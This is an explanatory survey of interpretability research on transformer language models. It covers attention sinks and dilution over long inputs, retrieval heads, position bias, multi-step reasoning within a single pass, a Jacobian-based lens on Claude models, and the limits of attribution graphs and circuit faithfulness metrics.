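If two inputs produce the same final vector at the last position, the model must respond to both in the same way. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved that this nearly happens with some long inputs. They compared a text with a copy that repeats the last token. If the effect of position fades with distance, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the text grows. They call this representational collapse.

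Averaging causes these errors, as it does in counting, because 1,000 identical tokens have the same average as 1,001. Rounding makes the problem worse. If a head averages 999 ones and a single zero, the result is 0.999. A common 16-bit number format, bfloat16, has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so it stores the average as 1, the same as if there were no zero.

In Gemma 7B, the vectors for two strings of repeated digits became almost indistinguishable at a length of about 50. The vectors for strings of varied digits took longer to converge. When the task was to copy a string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

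Google's Gemini 1.5 made errors of this kind in 2024. It was asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, and it began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first. A hint that the digit might not be a one also helped a lot, so the model could still pass on the zero if it attended to it. The failure therefore seems to come from attention, rather than proving that the final vector couldn't hold the answer. Ordinary text rarely repeats one token hundreds of times, so full collapse is probably rare outside such tests.

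### Why heads attend to the first token

Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head always has to attend to something. When no token is relevant, many heads put most of their attention on the first one. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

A model can save memory by keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens. The table shows how this affects Llama-2-13B's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would make the model as uncertain as it is.

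| Tokens kept | Perplexity on a book |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing the first few tokens of an input with line breaks works almost as well as keeping the originals, so the position of these tokens matters much more than their meaning. When they are removed, the heads' attention shifts to tokens that would normally get very little. Keeping them let models process 4 million tokens stably, but the models still couldn't use text that had been dropped.

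The first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key lines up closely with the queries, while its value vector is short, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. Attending to the first token in effect switches the head off.

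Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks protect a model from over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across positions, so after many layers the vectors at different positions could become too similar. When the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the change spread to other positions much more if they had removed the marker that normally starts the text.

If this account is right, larger models and longer texts should require more sinks. The researchers trained models with 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks when the training texts had 128 tokens, but many when the texts were longer. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

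Dilution also weakens sinks. If the first token's score is 10 higher than every other token's, it gets about 96% of a head's attention at 1,000 tokens but only about 2% at a million, and the head then adds an average of irrelevant tokens to the stream. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that sinks tend to weaken as texts get longer. Long inputs can therefore cause errors in two ways, by spreading out the attention of heads that need to focus and by activating heads that should do nothing.

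### Gates, sparse attention and hybrids

A gate gives a head another way to switch off. In its simplest form, the head's output at position i becomes

σ(w · xᵢ) × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where w is a learned vector, vⱼ is the value at position j, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the current position's vector, so a longer text doesn't directly weaken it. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 30 variants in models of 1.7 and 15 billion parameters. A gate at this point consistently improved performance, reduced sinks and helped with texts longer than those in training.

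*Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) covers sparse attention, in which each position attends only to selected earlier tokens. It also reports scores on RULER, a test of retrieval and reasoning over long texts.

| Input length (tokens) | Standard | Sparse | Gated | Gated and sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| 64,000 | 37.5 | 42.4 | 66.6 | 69.5 |
| 128,000 | 31.7 | 36.8 | 58.8 | 62.2 |

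For the two longer lengths, the researchers stretched the models' positional encoding beyond its original range. Gating accounts for most of the gain, although it can't restore a relevant token's lost share of attention. Sparse attention directly limits dilution by reducing the number of competing tokens, but it helped much less. This suggests heads that failed to switch off did more damage here than heads that failed to focus. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) aims to extend sparse attention to a million tokens.

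In the model with both changes, the first token got less than 4% of the attention, compared with nearly half in the standard model. A model can therefore read long texts without sinks. Barbero and colleagues found that removing the starting marker from a model trained to rely on it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, but a model with gates may never learn to rely on the marker.

Veličković and colleagues recommend research on hybrid designs that depend less on softmax. Linear and sigmoid attention don't force the weights to add up to 1, so they avoid this kind of dilution, but they make it harder to rank items. Hybrids already in use keep a few softmax attention layers, so any lookup that depends on those layers can still be diluted.

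### The heads that retrieve information

Language models mostly use a small share of their attention heads to find a particular sentence in a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park in unrelated text and asked models about it. They scored each head by the share of the sentence's tokens that received its strongest attention as the model copied them. In models from four families, about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and the researchers call these retrieval heads.

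Switching off the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on this test below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads had a much weaker effect. With some retrieval heads switched off, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With all of them switched off, it still wrote fluently but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

The heads matter for more practical tasks too. When Wu and colleagues switched them off in Mistral-7B, its score on questions about recent news articles fell by up to 23.1%. The model also got worse at step-by-step reasoning, because this requires referring back to the question and earlier steps. Its accuracy hardly changed when it answered directly from memory.

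Errors made by intact models help distinguish the two explanations. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. In other errors, they attended to the wrong passage. Dilution would instead spread attention thinly over many tokens. These heads seem to have failed to match the question to the right passage, a failure that better training might fix.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) describes an attempt to strengthen retrieval heads through training. For each prompt, the researchers generated one answer normally and another with the retrieval heads switched off, then trained the model to prefer the first. They tested the method on *HELMET* (2024), a collection of long-text tasks. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 46.40 to 48.68. When they switched off other heads instead, the score rose only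 to 47.19, so about two thirds of the gain came from targeting retrieval heads. But Qwen3-8B gained slightly more when the heads were chosen at random.

The training examples averaged only about 560 tokens, so models can get better at long inputs without training on long texts. However, Llama's score at 8,000 tokens also rose, from 56.03 to 58.14, and the drop between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens barely changed, from 9.6 points to 9.5. The training improved the model at every length but did little to stop its score from falling as inputs got longer.

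### Whether the U-shape comes from architecture or training

The transformer design favors some positions even before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, starts from the fact that an untrained model's attention scores are close to zero, so each position spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and all earlier positions. With two attention layers and no residual connections, the influence of token j on the last of L tokens is

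(1/L) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/L) ≈ (1/L) ln(L/j)

Early tokens have more influence because they can reach the end through more intermediate positions. In a text of 1,000 tokens, token 10 has about 4.6 times the average influence, token 500 has 0.7 times and token 990 has 0.01 times. Adding layers increases the advantage of the earliest tokens. Residual connections create the other end of the U by carrying the last token's vector straight to the output.

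Chowdhury measured how sensitive the final vector of Qwen2-0.5B was to each of 2,048 tokens. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times after. Switching off rotary encoding left the untrained model's pattern almost unchanged, so the encoding didn't cause it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) presents a related theory that also includes positional encoding. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, its predictions matched the measured influence of each position far better than those of simpler versions.

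As Chowdhury acknowledges, sensitivity isn't the same as retrieval accuracy. The untrained model also favors only the last token, whereas Liu and colleagues' models did well with whole passages near the end. Training spread this effect over the last 10% to 15% of the text. Barbero and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that models learn to favor recent text because it usually matters most for predicting the next word. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) combines the two accounts by proposing that training determines which positions gain influence, while the residual connections separately favor the end.

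Training can also produce the U-shape in accuracy. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list usually began at the start, while models that had to recall only the last few items favored the end. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy was U-shaped. Disrupting the attention sinks removed the advantage of early items. But Llama 3.2 1B recalled nearly every item at every position, so learning both tasks doesn't always lower accuracy in the middle, at least on such short lists.

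The most direct evidence that training contributes to the loss of information in the middle comes from changing only the data. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes further training of Mistral-7B on questions whose answers could be anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This largely overcame the loss, so the architecture doesn't make it unavoidable. The U-shape also isn't universal. In tests of up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and often did better with the middle than with the start. A built-in advantage for early tokens can't explain that by itself.

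Position effects therefore seem to depend mostly on training, which can strengthen or counteract a bias in the architecture. Dilution depends on both architecture and training, because any fixed model that uses softmax will lose focus at some length, but training determines the scores and therefore that length. A token with a lead of 10 keeps at least half of the attention up to about 22,000 tokens, and one with a lead of 14 up to about 1.2 million. Larger leads require larger weights or longer internal vectors, and Veličković and colleagues warn that large weights encourage overfitting and make the wrong token more likely to get the highest score.

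## How much reasoning fits in one pass, and what written steps add

Some short questions are hard for a model even when it has stored every fact they involve. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it has to find the state before it can look up the capital. In a single pass, it must do both steps within a fixed number of layers.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows both a two-step path to this answer and a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In the two-step path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate a group of features that favors naming some capital. The Texas features and this group together raise the score of "Austin".

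When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favor capitals, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the second step works on whichever state the first step supplies, which a memorized sentence would not do. Some replacements that weren't U.S. states also worked, but only when the researchers made them stronger.

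### When the first answer comes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such chains in six open models, using 82,020 questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They dropped any question that a model still got right when "Imagine" or "the performer of" was removed, since a shortcut would be enough to answer it.

To find out when a model had identified John Lennon, researchers used a method called Patchscopes, which copies the model's internal vectors into a second prompt that gets the model to describe what they represent. The intermediate name usually appeared in early layers, at the end of the phrase that refers to it, and the final answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the question. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate name appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5 when the model answered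 correctly.

This order can make a model fail even if it stores both facts. Suppose only layers 5 to 12 can supply the name of Lennon's spouse. The model can still retrieve her name if "Lennon" appears at layer 9, but not if it appears at layer 13, because those layers have already run. On questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong despite storing both facts, the intermediate name appeared later, at layer 11.9 on average. But only four of the six models showed such a delay.

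Biran and colleagues found better evidence with a method they call back-patching. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and let the pass continue, so the early layers could process the later result. For up to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. The best choice varied, so the figure measures how often the model could finish the chain, not how much a fixed rule for choosing layers would improve it.

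The same account predicts that models will have trouble combining facts they learned separately. Training on "Lennon's spouse is Ono" teaches the model to look up Ono when "Lennon" appears in the text. It doesn't train the model to store a second copy of the fact in later layers, where the model would need it if "Lennon" were an intermediate answer. In 2024 Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models on invented facts and found that the models could not combine two facts from separate documents without writing out the steps, but could when both facts had appeared in the same document.

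Models seem to process longer chains less sequentially. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. They found no inversion on two-step questions. They propose that early MLP layers recall many related facts at once, and that later attention layers select among them.

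That may be right, but Patchscopes can make an answer seem to appear earlier than it does. The second prompt passes through layers of its own, which could complete a step that was still unfinished in the original run. Some four-step questions may also have shortcuts, because Liu and colleagues selected them by whether the model answered correctly. The evidence for step-by-step recall is therefore good for two steps but weak for four.

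### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 a group at Anthropic described a common format for intermediate answers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer. For a single text, the answer is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. They averaged it over 1,000 texts:

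J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and the average covers every t and every t′ at or after it. To read a vector h_ℓ, they apply the matrix and then the model's usual output steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's final rescaling. The result ranks every token by how much the vector tends to make the model write it, immediately or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes every layer uses the same directions. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (0, 1), and later layers convert this to (1, 0), which the unembedding matrix maps to "spider". The logit lens would miss the word, but the Jacobian lens would find it because J_ℓ includes that conversion.

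At each layer ℓ, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, which is a row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions can overlap and together span the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be written as a sum of positive multiples of at most k token directions, where k is usually no more than 25.

The lens gives meaningful words in the layers from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the network. In these layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the stream. After these layers, the lens mostly shows the next token.

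Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any point, and one or two in any single layer. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of the brain inspired the study, discuss this with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They note that people can keep only three or four items in working memory, and suggest that several token directions often describe the same object or scene.

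### Swapping a spider for an ant

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the stream lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

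Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as expected from a two-step process. If the first swap worked only because the direction for "ant" overlaps with the one for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also built a direction for each intermediate answer without using the lens, by averaging vectors from texts that imply that answer. Only about 10% to 15% of the variation in these directions came from the J-space. Yet swapping just that part changed the answer to 61% of 90 questions, while swapping all the rest changed 28%. When they also held the relevant J-space values fixed, swapping the rest changed only 6%, so most of the effect comes from the small J-space part.

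An arithmetic example shows a longer chain of steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Opus 4.5, the lens ranked 21 highest at about 71% of the network's depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

A shared format would let many circuits use the same result. Gurnee and colleagues tried the same kind of swap on questions that apply different functions to one item, such as the capital, language or continent of France. The swap worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the original word was only weakly present. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space directions as to ordinary ones.

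### What suppressing the J-space damages

Gurnee and colleagues tested how much a model depends on the J-space by removing the ten strongest token directions at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would affect intermediate results more than the output.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on analogies, translation, summaries, trivia questions, simple ciphers and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. But the model still classified sentiment, judged grammar, picked the odd one out, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before.

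Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for automatic processing. But the answer format may explain part of this split. In all five spared tasks, the model chooses from a few options or copies words from the text, while in the damaged ones it mostly has to produce an answer itself. Performance on trivia questions also declined, even though they often need only one fact, which doesn't fit a simple division between reasoning and recall.

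A second experiment avoids this problem by using the same information in different tasks. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Line breaking evidently has its own circuit, which is consistent with the earlier study of counting curves, and the model moves the count into the J-space when a question requires it.

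Dehaene and Naccache proposed adapting a memory test in which people or animals must link two stimuli separated by a short delay. Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

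It isn't clear how far these findings extend beyond Claude. Neel Nanda, who wrote one of the commentaries, tried to replicate them with two colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Some experiments worked, including those on intermediate results in another language. Those on arithmetic and rhyme did not, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was weaker. On two-step recall, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate one. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. A model might reach "Paris" by adding a direction for "capital city" to a general direction for France, which takes one step instead of two.

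The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what moves information into the J-space, and they can't predict which tasks will need it.

### Why written steps add depth

During a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. For example, a result from layer 20 can reach layer 21 at the same position or a later one. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can each build on the previous one, however long the prompt is.

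Writing a token removes this limit. The model turns its final vector into a word, then reads that word at the first layer of the next pass. In the Dallas question, writing "Texas" makes the intermediate answer available to every layer that might supply the capital. Back-patching has a similar effect, but it copies a vector from a later layer to an earlier one instead of writing a word. After 100 written tokens, a chain of dependent steps can be about 100 times as long as in a single pass.

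Take five cups in the order ABCDE and a list of swaps between positions. A model that writes the order after each swap produces this:

| Swap | New order |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | CBADE |
| 2 and 5 | CEADB |
| 1 and 2 | ECADB |
| 3 and 4 | ECDAB |

Each new order depends only on the previous one and a single swap. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so the model needs to handle only 1,200 cases, and it can use the same weights for each line.

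Giving only the final order in a single pass is much harder. This problem is among the hardest in NC1, so a transformer of fixed depth could solve it for lists of every length only if TC0 and NC1 were equal. Parity is the same game with two cups, where each 1 swaps the cups and each 0 leaves them in place. But parity is in TC0, so written steps help mainly by making it easier to learn.

Even with five cups, a model could in principle track many swaps in one pass. As in k-hop induction, it could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 1,000 swaps, and a model with dozens of layers might have room for that many rounds if it learned the method in training. The method fails when a stretch of steps has too many possible starting points to summarize in advance, as when a model has to run an arbitrary computer program. Nobody knows a general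 way to shorten such chains, so written steps should help most with them.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that the gain depends on how many steps a model can write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can do any task that, like the cups, requires tracking which of a fixed number of states something is in. If it can grow as any power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume a slight change to the usual rescaling.

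These theorems describe what some set of weights could do. A trained model also makes mistakes, and one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and the model never corrects itself, it will complete a chain of 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

Written steps also reduce the need to keep intermediate results inside the network. Removing the J-space hurt Sonnet 4.5's answers to school math problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

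### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A written token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers could carry up to 64,000 bits. Some researchers therefore let a model reason by feeding its vectors back in as input. They hoped that one vector could represent several possible next steps, so that the model wouldn't have to commit to a single step.

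Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that this rarely happens. They first tested Soft Thinking, which feeds a model a weighted average of token embeddings instead of the single most likely token. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the resulting vectors were nearly identical to those from the single token, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. The weights were usually concentrated on one token, and when they weren't, the alternatives were often punctuation.

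Researchers tested Coconut, a method that trains a model to use its last internal vector as its next input. The models had to follow chains of statements such as "Every dax is a wug" and decide which of two conclusions was true. Those trained from scratch did a simplified version of the task. After training, the researchers removed the vector steps to see how much the models needed them.

| Model | Accuracy with vector steps | Without them |
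|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, already pretrained | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, already pretrained | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The pretrained models had learned to find the answer before the first vector step and then carry it through the later steps. GPT-2 scored higher this way than the 85.3% it reached with ordinary written steps. The training therefore improved the model by teaching it to do more in one pass. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they gradually removed the written steps from multiplication.

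The models trained from scratch did use their vectors to represent several routes at once. At each step, they gave most of the probability to the correct next item and some to its neighbors. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary pretraining, arguing that predicting one token at a time trains a model to settle on a single option in its last layers. In Pythia-1B, this tendency grew gradually during training, and a copy with random weights didn't have it.

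Width also mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with 2 wide layers reached 96.0%, compared with 72.4% for one with 12 narrow layers. This makes sense if each vector has to keep several candidates apart. But the task is artificial and the models are small. The study didn't cover models that learn vector steps through reinforcement learning or models that run the same layers repeatedly, either of which might do better.

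### How far silent reasoning could grow

Nanda expects larger models to do more in a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space changes with size. Their arithmetic example allows a rough estimate of how many dependent steps fit in one pass. If each step takes about 8% of the network's depth, the layers between 38% and 92% have room for six or seven.

A deeper model can fit more reasoning steps in one pass if each step takes a fixed number of layers, but not if each step takes a fixed share of them. Biran and colleagues' results are weak evidence for a fixed share. The intermediate answer appeared at layer 8.9 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and at layer 27.1 of 80 in Llama 3 70B, so the first step took about three times as many layers in a network 2.5 times as deep. If this pattern holds in general, extra layers may make each step more reliable without adding steps. Two models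 are too few to settle this, especially since they also differ in width.

A better test would be to train some models that differ only in depth and others that differ only in width. Each would follow chains of random, invented facts from the prompt, such as who reports to whom, without writing anything before the answer. Using random facts would rule out most shortcuts. The longest chain the models can follow should grow in proportion to the number of layers if they follow one link at a time, and should double with each fixed number of added layers if they combine links in pairs.

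Chains of remembered facts need a separate test, because a model can't look up Lennon's spouse before it has identified Lennon. Combining links in pairs wouldn't help unless the model had already stored the combined fact. Researchers could vary how often training presents a fact as the second step of a chain. If storage in the wrong layers is the main problem, presenting facts this way more often should help the model combine the same facts in new ways, even without extra layers. Researchers could then swap each intermediate answer for another to test whether the model had used it.

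## How far circuit explanations can be trusted

The attribution graph for the Dallas question describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed one sentence. Researchers would like to learn more from it, such as whether the model finds other capitals the same way. How much they can learn depends on how much of the computation the graph captures and whether the model uses the same circuit when the wording changes.

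### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method. They first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector from features, whereas a transcoder reads an MLP layer's input and predicts its output. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the strengths of the features at that layer are

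a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

where JumpReLU replaces every value below a learned threshold with zero. The predicted MLP output is

ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ D_k→ℓ a_k

The sum covers every layer k up to ℓ, and D_k→ℓ holds the vectors that features from layer k write at layer ℓ. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token on average.

Substituting these predictions for the MLP layers gives a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever a prediction differs from the real MLP output. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling at their values in the original model. The result reproduces the original output exactly, but only because the error terms correct the predictions.

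Once these parts are frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum. Feature s contributes its strength times a fixed weight to feature t:

A_s→t = a_s w_s→t

Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from a Texas feature, 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 from a feature that favors capitals, and 0.2 from an error term. The graph then attributes 60% of the feature's input to the Texas feature, 30% to the capital feature, and 10% to the error term, which nobody can interpret.

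Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. A pruning program removes the features that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, which explain about 20% less of the behavior than the full set. The researchers then group related features by hand.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas graph is therefore good evidence that Haiku can reason in two steps, but not that it usually does.

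Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the replacement model works without error terms. In an 18-layer research model, it predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. They made the test harder by leaving out tokens that the original had predicted with more than 80% confidence.

Small gaps at each step compound. In the graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", about 80% of the input to the important parts came from features or tokens rather than error terms, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. Paths in another graph from the same paper averaged 2.3 steps, and 0.8 to the power 2.3 is 0.60, which roughly accounts for the difference.

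Some graphs explain almost nothing. When someone asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals and misspelled words, the graph couldn't show why the model refused, because nearly everything in it at those words was an error term. The graphs also normally include only active features, so they omit features that matter because something has switched them off, as with the "can't answer" features.

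A missing feature is also hard to interpret. Before Claude Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for the line's last word, such as "rabbit", are sometimes already active. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the features needed to detect the plan.

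For these reasons, the researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the change in the second feature when they removed the first. Some of this agreement is not independent evidence, because their method holds attention and some MLP outputs fixed during the test, so a feature's direct effect on the next one almost has to match the graph. Effects further along, especially on the model's answer, are more informative.

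The effects of suppressing features can be hard to predict. When a model was computing 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. The graph correctly identified features that control the last digit, but it did not exactly predict the effect of suppressing them.

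### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention keeps a head's OV circuit in the graph but leaves out its QK circuit, so the graph shows what information the head moved but not why it attended where it did. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Haiku's graph for this text connects the first "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally" and leaves out the match between the two "Aunts".

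The omission matters more when the whole task is choosing where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model chose 1945. They searched separately and found three features that were active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They could only guess how the features directed attention.

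In principle, the same kind of sum can explain attention. If the streams at two positions are sums of features with strengths a_s and b_t and directions d_s and d_t, the attention score between them is

Σₛ Σₜ a_s b_t (d_sᵀ W_QK d_t)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. But with 235 active features at each position, one head has about 55,000 terms for each pair of positions.

In preliminary experiments at Anthropic in 2025, described in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for a simpler description of attention by training transcoders whose features could move between positions using a mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. A dictionary trained on heads from two layers together also did better than two separate ones. A single attention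 behavior seems to be spread over several heads, and even over layers, so explaining heads one at a time may be misleading.

They had less success in explaining which tokens attention heads attend to. They tried to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features, but about 1,000 pairs that performed induction accounted for nearly all of the result, and adding more barely improved it. In July 2025, Anthropic added contributions from feature pairs to its attribution graphs, which can explain where a head attends when the important pairs are few and easy to interpret.

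### Attention weights as explanations

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued against reading explanations directly from attention weights, even though this would be much easier than tracing circuits. They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, mostly on text classification. The words with the most attention were often not the ones whose removal changed the prediction most. For many texts, they also found very different attention weights that gave almost the same prediction.

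Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without checking that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention, and found this harder than choosing weights for one text at a time. They also found that some of the tasks barely needed attention, so those tasks couldn't show whether it explained anything. They argued that an explanation can still be useful when another one is possible.

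Both papers predate most work on transformer circuits, but their dispute still applies to transformers. A transformer head may give most of its weight to the first token and copy almost nothing from it, a pattern called an attention sink. The weight shows where information could have come from, but researchers still have to check what the head copied and whether later layers used it.

### Scores that change with the test

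Interventions can test a circuit explanation, but the results depend on how the intervention is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, made small changes to the test that had given GPT-2 small's name circuit a score of 87%. When they replaced only the connections the circuit left out, instead of whole heads' outputs, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the supposed circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Replacing values at every token position, rather than only at those outside the circuit's description, lowered the scores.

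The percentage also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces the extreme values mainly to the formula, which divides the circuit's effect by the full model's. If the circuit's effect is 0.5 and the full model's is 0.01, the score is 5,000%, even though the two effects differ by only 0.49. This explains the outliers, but an average can still mislead readers who don't look at the individual prompts.

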